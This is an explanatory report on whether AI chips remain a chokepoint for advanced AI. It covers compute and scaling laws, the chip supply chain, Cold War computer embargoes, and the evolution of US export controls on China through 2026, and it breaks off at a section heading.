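# Are Chips Still a Chokepoint for Advanced AI?

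## What does it mean to call chips a chokepoint for AI?

AI chips are processors built to do the many simultaneous calculations that modern artificial intelligence requires. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful ones out of China through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or technology abroad. The policy is based on the idea that chips are a chokepoint for AI, meaning that developers need them, only a few companies make them, no substitute works nearly as well, and a government can withhold them.

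### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. A computer combines the weights with an input, mostly by multiplying and adding, to produce an output, such as an answer to a question. Few of these operations depend on each other's results, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which works through a few streams of instructions very fast. Nvidia's GPUs, the best-known AI chips, descend from graphics processors that researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei do the same job.

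Compute, or computing power, is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) or in chips of a reference type, most often Nvidia's H100 from 2022. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak rates come from chip specifications, and performance in use can differ.

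Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, computers process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's weights. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training a leading model takes so much computation that developers split the work across many connected chips. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs to train, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. IFP, another Washington think tank, estimates that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do the same training.

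Companies keep paying for larger training runs because larger runs have kept producing better models. This pattern is described by scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error tends to fall as a power of the compute used in training, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. The laws are less reliable for predicting how well a model will do on a particular task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips.

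Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen. But a popular service has to answer many people at once, which takes many more. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference, or running trained models, and Nvidia has put inference at 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. A developer without enough chips may therefore be unable to build a leading model or to offer one widely.

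### From design to data centre

Engineers first design the chip by laying out its transistors, of which an H100 has 80 billion, and then send the files to a factory. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer. Its chips supplied 67% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 18% for Google's and 11% for Amazon's, according to Stanford University figures cited in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Google's partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google is also American, so a shift from Nvidia to Google would not move chip design out of the United States.

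The factory prints the design using lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, to mark out the circuits. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and print more coarsely. Chipmaking also requires many other kinds of equipment, and most of the other large toolmakers are American or Japanese. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

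TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share covers all kinds of chips. TSMC's position is stronger in AI chips, since it makes nearly all of those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Huawei is the exception, relying on a separate manufacturing chain because American controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

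High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to the processor. Without them, the processor would sit idle for lack of data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The lead between the two Korean firms is in flux. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue and Samsung 33% in the second quarter of 2026, then cites the investment bank Bernstein's estimate that Samsung moved ahead in the third.

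TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins the parts, with a process that sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres. No single company dominates that last step, but the United States does. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

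The scarcest part of this chain has changed from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory did. A shortage is different from a chokepoint. Nvidia's customers get past a shortage when suppliers expand, but the added supply doesn't help a buyer that no supplier is allowed to serve. No single government controls the whole chain. American companies are at both ends, but the machines, the foundry and most of the memory are abroad, so the United States can withhold them only if allied governments cooperate or American law applies to foreign firms.

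### Why governments look to compute

AI developers also need data, algorithms (the methods for training and running models) and skilled people. According to the American Action Forum, China has ample data and talent, and compute is one of the few inputs that is both scarce and open to control. Sastry and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that four properties set compute apart from the other inputs.

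Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on four properties, and no other input to AI high on any of them. Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in one place, and 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by cutting its power if necessary. Public data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a good way to count talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated, as described above. Among the other inputs, data rates lowest on detectability and concentration, algorithms on detectability and excludability, and talent on quantifiability.

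These ratings are judgements, and the paper acknowledges weaknesses in the high ones. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it trains AI models or hosts websites, and a determined government could build underground. An industry's concentration can also change over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats the case for governing compute but warns that the period in which so few companies can make advanced chips is ending.

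### Five conditions for a working chokepoint

The four properties explain why a government would reach for chips. Whether it then gets what it wants depends on five conditions:

1. AI needs the input. Extra compute has to keep buying capability that a developer could not get from better methods or better data.
2. Few companies supply it, and their governments are willing to act together. Where one ally holds back and another sells, the buyer changes supplier.
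3. Substitutes are poor. The excluded country must be unable to make up the loss with home-made chips, larger numbers of weaker ones or some other technology. Surprises do happen here: the Chinese foundry SMIC reached an advanced grade of chip in 2022 with the older DUV machines, by exposing each wafer several times, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible.
4. Governments can police access. Buyers can go through subsidiaries and middlemen, or rent chips in another country over a network and never import anything.
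5. The delay lasts long enough to matter. The Western allies' controls on technology for the Soviet bloc slowed its acquisition without preventing it, and how much a delay is worth depends on what the country imposing it does with the time.

A serious failure in any one of these conditions can undo the rest. For example, a monopoly supplier is little use if its chips reach the rival through a third country. But most of the conditions can be partly met, and they can change at different speeds. The questions that follow are about how far they hold.

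### Denying, delaying and limiting

People who say that chip controls work or have failed may mean any of three things. Controls might keep a rival from getting advanced AI at all. They might delay when the rival gets it. Or they might limit how much advanced AI the rival can run, and therefore how many users it can serve and how many experiments its researchers can try.

Evidence about one of these can be nearly useless for another. A Chinese model as good as the best American one would refute denial. It wouldn't settle the question of delay until someone worked out how much later it arrived. It would be very weak evidence about limits, because training one model can take a small part of a country's chips.

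CSIS's essay shows that a large national lead in AI chips need not stop a rival from matching the leader's largest training cluster. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The largest American training cluster he cites had some 100,000 GPUs, roughly 2% of the Chinese total, so China could match it by pooling chips in one laboratory. Harithas concludes that the right measure is the compute a country can concentrate, not its national total. He expects pooling to stop working if a single leading model comes to need millions of chips, as some experts forecast for 2030. He says the controls aim to raise the cost of entry, and he does not expect a perfect embargo.

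Concentration is a sensible measure for denial and delay, but the national total is the right one for limits. The gap in total computing power between the United States and China looks wider than a count of chips suggests, because American chips are more powerful on average. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

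### Holding back a rival or restraining everyone

A government might use a chokepoint to hold back a rival, as the United States is trying to do to China with its export controls. American companies may still buy as many chips as they can get, and the policy succeeds if China stays behind. Governments that control a chokepoint could also use it to restrain all developers, including their own, for example by capping the compute any developer may use. Sastry and colleagues discuss slowing the overall pace of AI as a possible use of compute policy, and Ansari surveys treaty proposals, including one for chips that halt after a set number of operations.

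Keeping chips from a rival and restraining everyone both rely on the same few suppliers, but restraining everyone is much harder. A government can keep a chip from a rival by refusing the sale, though smuggling can get around this. To restrain everyone, governments would have to know what the chips already in their own data centres are computing, and Ansari finds that tamper-resistant meters for this still need years of research and development. The two purposes can also conflict. Sastry and colleagues point out that denying chips to a country strengthens its incentive to make its own, and a worldwide limit would have to bind any new independent suppliers too.

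## Why did security planners settle on chips?

The United States withheld computers from a rival decades before anyone trained a large neural network, and American officials later applied much of that practice to AI chips. Research published between 2017 and 2022 gave them a new reason to do so by showing that AI models improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them.

### Computers under embargo

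The Western allies ran their embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in January 1950 and had 15 member countries by 1982, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). No treaty bound the members. They first banned most trade with the East, including needles and anchors, then narrowed the ban over the following decades to high technology, including computers, as the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes. By the 1970s, the European members wanted to sell computers to the East. The United States let Britain export its slower machines to keep it in CoCom, but continued to block exports of the fast ones.

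Officials measured computer speed by processing data rate, the number of bits a machine could handle per second. A presidential decision from the early 1970s, *U. S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, raised the limit for simplified licensing from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. In 1984 CoCom raised its ceiling to 48 million bits per second and freed most popular personal computers, including the Apple II, from controls, according to a press report of the time, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Another report, *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*, noted that CoCom also placed its first controls on the most advanced software.

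A limit of this kind treats computing power as a property of the machine, which made it easier to enforce. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) explains that supercomputers were large and heavy, came from a few suppliers in batches of tens or hundreds, carried serial numbers and needed the maker's support for years. Software was easy to hide and so easy to copy that one smuggled copy was enough to defeat the controls. The subpanel wanted controls on most computers to lapse after some years, since the machines soon became obsolete. It made an exception for the equipment used to make computer parts, because that equipment stays useful much longer and a country struggles to build its own industry without it.

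Fixed speed limits became harder to enforce as computers improved. In 1991 American officials still treated any machine above 100 million floating-point operations per second as a supercomputer, and experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed within the year. The number of sites to police would have risen from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could manage. GAO (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 1995 Stanford University study that put the lowest speed worth controlling at about 7 billion theoretical operations per second and predicted that controls below that speed would become increasingly ineffectual.

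### What the embargo did to Soviet computing

The Soviet Union did fall far behind. It made about 800 computers in 1970, while the United States made about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), and it had not yet begun regular production of machines with integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage.

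It is much harder to say how much of this the embargo caused. In 1971 the CIA reported that CoCom and American rules had so far kept the Soviet Union from getting the technology it badly needed to mass-produce integrated circuits. But the same analysts described an industry that would have struggled anyway. Workers did so much of the assembly by hand that two computers of the same model sometimes could not run the same programs. The factories offered so little service that buyers often had to repair the machines themselves.

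Imported technology did not always help the Soviets. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making computer memory from plated wire, with documentation detailed enough for the Soviets to build copies of the factory. The plant was rated to produce 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, a shortfall the CIA's 1985 report attributes to poor Soviet metals. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers.

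Most assessments therefore conclude that the embargo played a small part. Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that estimated the gap in semiconductors at eight to nine years and called export controls only "possibly" a factor. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, found that even studies designed to detect an effect had produced no substantial evidence that it was significant. They add that the gap persisted both after Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them ten years later. This is weak evidence that the controls did nothing, because the Soviet Union was buying and stealing Western technology throughout, and nobody knows how it would have done with open trade.

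In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although much of what they describe is smuggling and waste. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and Soviet policy made each other's effects worse. In 1967, within months of an American decision to license some computer production lines to Eastern Europe, Soviet leaders moved resources from their own computer research to acquiring Western machines and designs. Soviet progress then depended on what the country could buy, steal or copy. Cappiello's account fits the record better than the view that the controls simply worked or simply failed, but it implies that the embargo's success depended on a Soviet mistake.

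The shortages also fell unevenly. The CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority, low-volume projects, including military ones, but not for everyone else. An embargo can limit a country's total supply and still have little effect on the few programmes its government cares about most.

### Why compute looked decisive in AI

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, reviewed 70 years of AI research in a short 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded that general methods able to exploit more computation had far outperformed methods that relied on human knowledge. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves defeated programs built around the insights of strong players. Much the same happened later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's explanation was that computation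 keeps getting cheaper, which is not in itself a reason to think a government could make it scarce.

Chips became scarce because developers' demand for them grew so fast. In a 2018 post called *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capability about every two years, it would have grown about sevenfold. Growth was unusually fast in those years. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues looked at a longer period in 2022 and put the doubling time at about six months, but even at that pace leading developers would need many more chips each year.

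Scaling laws showed what the extra compute bought. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, trace the idea to researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, who found that performance improved as a power of model size and training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the finding to language models in 2020. Their law for compute has the form

L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. It is lower when the model gives the correct one a higher probability. C is the compute used in training, assuming developers divide it well between a larger model and more training. C₀ and the exponent α are constants fitted to the data, and α was about 0.05.

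Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Another tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by 11% again. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. Some of the trends that Kaplan's team measured held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and this regularity made compute look like a safe investment.

The formula implies that a government can hold back a rival by limiting its compute, but the effect on loss is small. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods ends up with a loss only about 12% higher. The formula doesn't measure the practical effect of that difference, which could be large. Gupta and Reddie point to reports of "emergent abilities", skills that large models have and smaller ones lack, as a reason governments came to fear a rival crossing some threshold of compute.

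Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised the picture in 2022 after training more than 400 models. Their law separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of word fragments it trains on. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28 (this α differs from Kaplan's). E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data.

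Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, but Hoffmann's team found that the model and the data should grow in about equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Under their formula, ten times more compute, divided well between model and data, removes about 30% of the loss above E. At Chinchilla's budget, that lowers the total loss only from about 1.93 to 1.86.

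Gupta and Reddie say that this work strengthened the belief that compute budgets set the limits of what was possible. Yet Chinchilla was a better model made without extra compute, by changing how it was trained. Researchers have since tried to estimate how much such changes, known as algorithmic progress, improve models.

### How the idea became policy

In their 2019 paper *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a theory of how governments could use such a dependence. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using it, can watch what passes through or cut a rival off. They called the power to cut off a rival the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian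 banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

Chips fit the theory imperfectly. A bank needs SWIFT every day, but a buyer can keep using a chip it already has, whatever the seller's government decides. Washington's leverage is over future supply. Levin and colleagues recount how it used that leverage in 2020 by barring manufacturers worldwide from supplying Huawei with chips made using American technology.

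Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in 2020 that developers needed specialised, leading-edge chips to build advanced AI affordably, and that the United States and its allies dominated the production of those chips. Khan also pressed for controls on the equipment China would need to make its own chips. Their colleague Ben Buchanan described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute. He thought that strategists overrated data as a chokepoint and that compute was the input America could withhold. Khan and Buchanan later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House.

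In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join in restricting lithography machines.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that kind of target 18 months later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the old approach as a "sliding scale", under which America needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He cited the controls on Russia, which he said had left it using dishwasher chips in military equipment, as proof that export controls could hurt an adversary. Three weeks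 after the speech, the Commerce Department issued the October 2022 rule on chips for China.

Under a sliding scale, a government allows exports of better machines as the frontier advances, as CoCom did each time it raised its limit. A government that wants the largest possible lead would keep the limit fixed. The National Academies had considered a fixed limit a defect because ordinary computers would overtake it. A fixed limit can still serve Sullivan's purpose, as long as the chips above it do not become as common as desktop computers did.

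Sullivan called advanced chips foundational and named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that multiply a country's strength in other areas. He did not mention scaling laws. Research on compute helped make chips an attractive target, but the goal he announced was much broader than slowing the training of language models.

### Does the Cold War logic still apply?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, grants that restricting early semiconductors made sense because computing power then depended almost entirely on hardware. It says this logic "no longer cleanly transfers" to AI, because developers now also gain from more efficient algorithms, better model design and cheaper ways of running models. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at much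 lower cost than its American rivals despite the controls.

But software made up for weak hardware in the Cold War too. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), by a team of American and Russian specialists, reports that Soviet designers linked slow processors to work in parallel, while users put great effort into models and algorithms that compensated for poor machines. The Russian members of the team considered this very successful for high-priority applications, but it did not bring Soviet computing as a whole level with the West. Clever methods developed under scarcity therefore don't prove that the old reasoning no longer holds.

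Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, but a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms. This is the best reply to Chatham House, although its strength depends on how quickly methods spread and whether they work equally well at every scale. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It also recommends compute thresholds for training as one of several layers of control, which makes sense only if compute still matters. Its argument is strongest against relying on chips alone.

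A better reason to doubt the comparison is that China is a far more capable rival than the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry point out that China sells technology to the world, recruits specialists from firms such as ASML and TSMC, and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. The Soviet Union could do little of this. Levin and colleagues see some of the same organisational problems in China but judge its firms generally better at absorbing American technology. If bureaucracy caused most of the Soviet technological lag that people attribute to CoCom, controls on China will have to achieve more by themselves.

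The supply chain favours the controls more now than it did at the end of the Cold War. At that time, companies were making standard microprocessors by the hundred thousand. Goodman and colleagues noted that tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase and that they were widely available outside CoCom's member countries. AI chips are also small enough to smuggle, but few companies can make good ones, and a cluster large enough to train a leading model is more like the supercomputers that officials could keep track of.

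### Is compute a measure of danger?

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, object instead that planners began by treating compute as a bottleneck for frontier research and ended up treating it as a measure of weapons risk, without settling what they meant by a weapon. They don't claim that compute is irrelevant. The "LLM mirage" of their title, named after large language models, is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it.

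Gupta and Reddie cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example. The order was justified by the risk that AI would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but it set its threshold for models at 10^26 training operations, regardless of what the model could do. Dangerous systems can be far smaller. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. A Chinese-origin dataset called *Zhousidun* is meant for training systems to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have also used drug-discovery software to design thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

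Gupta and Reddie argue that controls with a vague purpose are politically easy to trade away. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to manage the worldwide spread of AI chips and models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December the Trump administration approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think officials would have found such reversals harder to justify if they had first defined the harm they wanted to prevent. They propose testing whether particular combinations of data, algorithms and hardware can perform dangerous tasks, then basing the thresholds on the results.

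Sullivan's speech suggests the best reply. He wanted the largest possible lead in a technology that supports both the economy and the armed forces, and that aim doesn't require compute to measure how dangerous a particular model is. The fact that a small targeting model can run on a drone is therefore a weak argument against seeking that lead. But the October 2022 controls were also meant to slow China's military modernisation, and small models matter a great deal for that purpose.

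The reply also does not solve the political problem. An official told to keep the largest possible lead still has no way to decide whether selling an older chip gives up too much of that lead. Tests of dangerous capabilities would help with that decision, but they might not have prevented the H200 sales, because an administration that wants a trade deal can reinterpret a test result as easily as it can change a limit on chip speed.

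## What do the export controls restrict, and how have they changed?

American export controls on AI cover finished chips, chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory and foundry work for outside designers. Since November 19, 2026, they have also covered foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, added most of these restrictions after Chinese buyers or their suppliers found a legal way round an earlier rule. The Trump administration has also loosened the controls on finished chips.

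A company that wants to sell a listed item applies to BIS for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS refuses almost every application, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to some foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment, so BIS can require a licence even for a chip made in Taiwan. Many of the requirements apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, which matters most for AI.

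### Scoring a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length stops a seller from changing a chip's TPP by quoting a different format. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. BIS uses the rate without this shortcut, 1,979 trillion, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same.

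The first rule, of October 7, 2022, required a licence for China if a chip scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, it stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips there. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. BIS judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for treating link speed as a chokepoint when manufacturers could understate it or sell chips with adjustable speeds. It also says BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

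A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that sellers could not avoid the rule by replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100 has a density of about 19. A lower tier covers some chips that fall short of these limits.

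Nvidia's published specifications give the following scores:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed since April 2025; BIS began granting them that summer |
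| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted |

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but it moves data to and from its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. That makes it much better at running models than its TPP suggests, because a chip generating responses often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, because of the chip's memory and link speeds. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

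Allowing sales of the H200 was a much larger concession. The chip has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than three times the 2022 limit. President Trump approved sales in December 2025, and on January 15, 2026, BIS published a rule moving the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, including the B200.

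The rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal of rules, sets several conditions. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China won't take foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips' performance, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre services company Introl, also lists a 25% tariff.

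The volume cap protects American buyers from shortages, but it does little to hold Chinese computing power to a fixed level because the cap rises with American purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and creates problems for enforcement.

### Machines and memory

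The October 2022 rule also restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. It covered machines for making logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16- and 14-nanometre grades or finer. These grades are names for generations of manufacturing, and lower numbers mean finer ones. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make chips at those grades, which affected engineers as well as equipment sellers. In October 2023, BIS added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 21 other countries under arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

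Until December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was largely free of controls, so a Chinese designer that managed to get processors made could buy the memory from South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule controls memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. This limit applies to memory sold separately. HBM already packaged with a processor follows the rules for the processor, so a licence to export an H20 or H200 to China also covers its memory.

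The same rule restricted more chipmaking equipment and added new foreign direct product rules, which widened American authority over machines made abroad. BIS exempted countries that adopted matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. It also added 140 companies to its Entity List, which bars them from receiving most American goods without a licence, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

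Foreign companies with factories in China are a special case. Samsung and SK Hynix once had standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. Introl reports that they now have annual licences, so Washington decides each year whether to renew them.

### Foundries working for other companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 might design its own chip and pay a foreign foundry to make it. The foundry may not know what the chip is for or who is behind the order. In 2024, for example, analysts found circuits made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip.

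Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip at the 16- or 14-nanometre grade or finer is a restricted AI chip. At first they could overcome that presumption in three ways. The designer could have approved or authorised status from the US government, the foundry could do its own verification, or a packaging company on an American-approved list could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, less than half as many as an H100.

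Under the November 2026 rule, designers can rely only on approved or authorised status if they or their ultimate parent company are in a country where AI chips need a licence. The rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting a design into parts that each fall below the transistor limit, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). It also affects honest small designers, who had used the two routes it closed because they lacked approved status. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and 이 reports concern in South Korea about lost business.

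### The Diffusion Rule

These controls mainly targeted China and a limited group of other countries, so buyers elsewhere could import chips and pass them on. To close this gap, the outgoing Biden administration proposed worldwide controls in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with broad exceptions for 18 allies and limited quantities for most other countries. It also placed the first controls on model weights, covering the most powerful models whose weights developers keep private.

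In many countries, one exception to the AI diffusion rule let a single company receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

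The decision left it unclear whether Chinese companies still needed a licence to receive advanced chips at subsidiaries in other countries, such as Malaysia. They had needed one since November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten that provision, and lawyers could not be sure what remained of it once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS did not settle the question until May 31, 2026, when it confirmed that the requirement still applied wherever the subsidiary was. BIS (2026) also told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

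### Renting chips abroad

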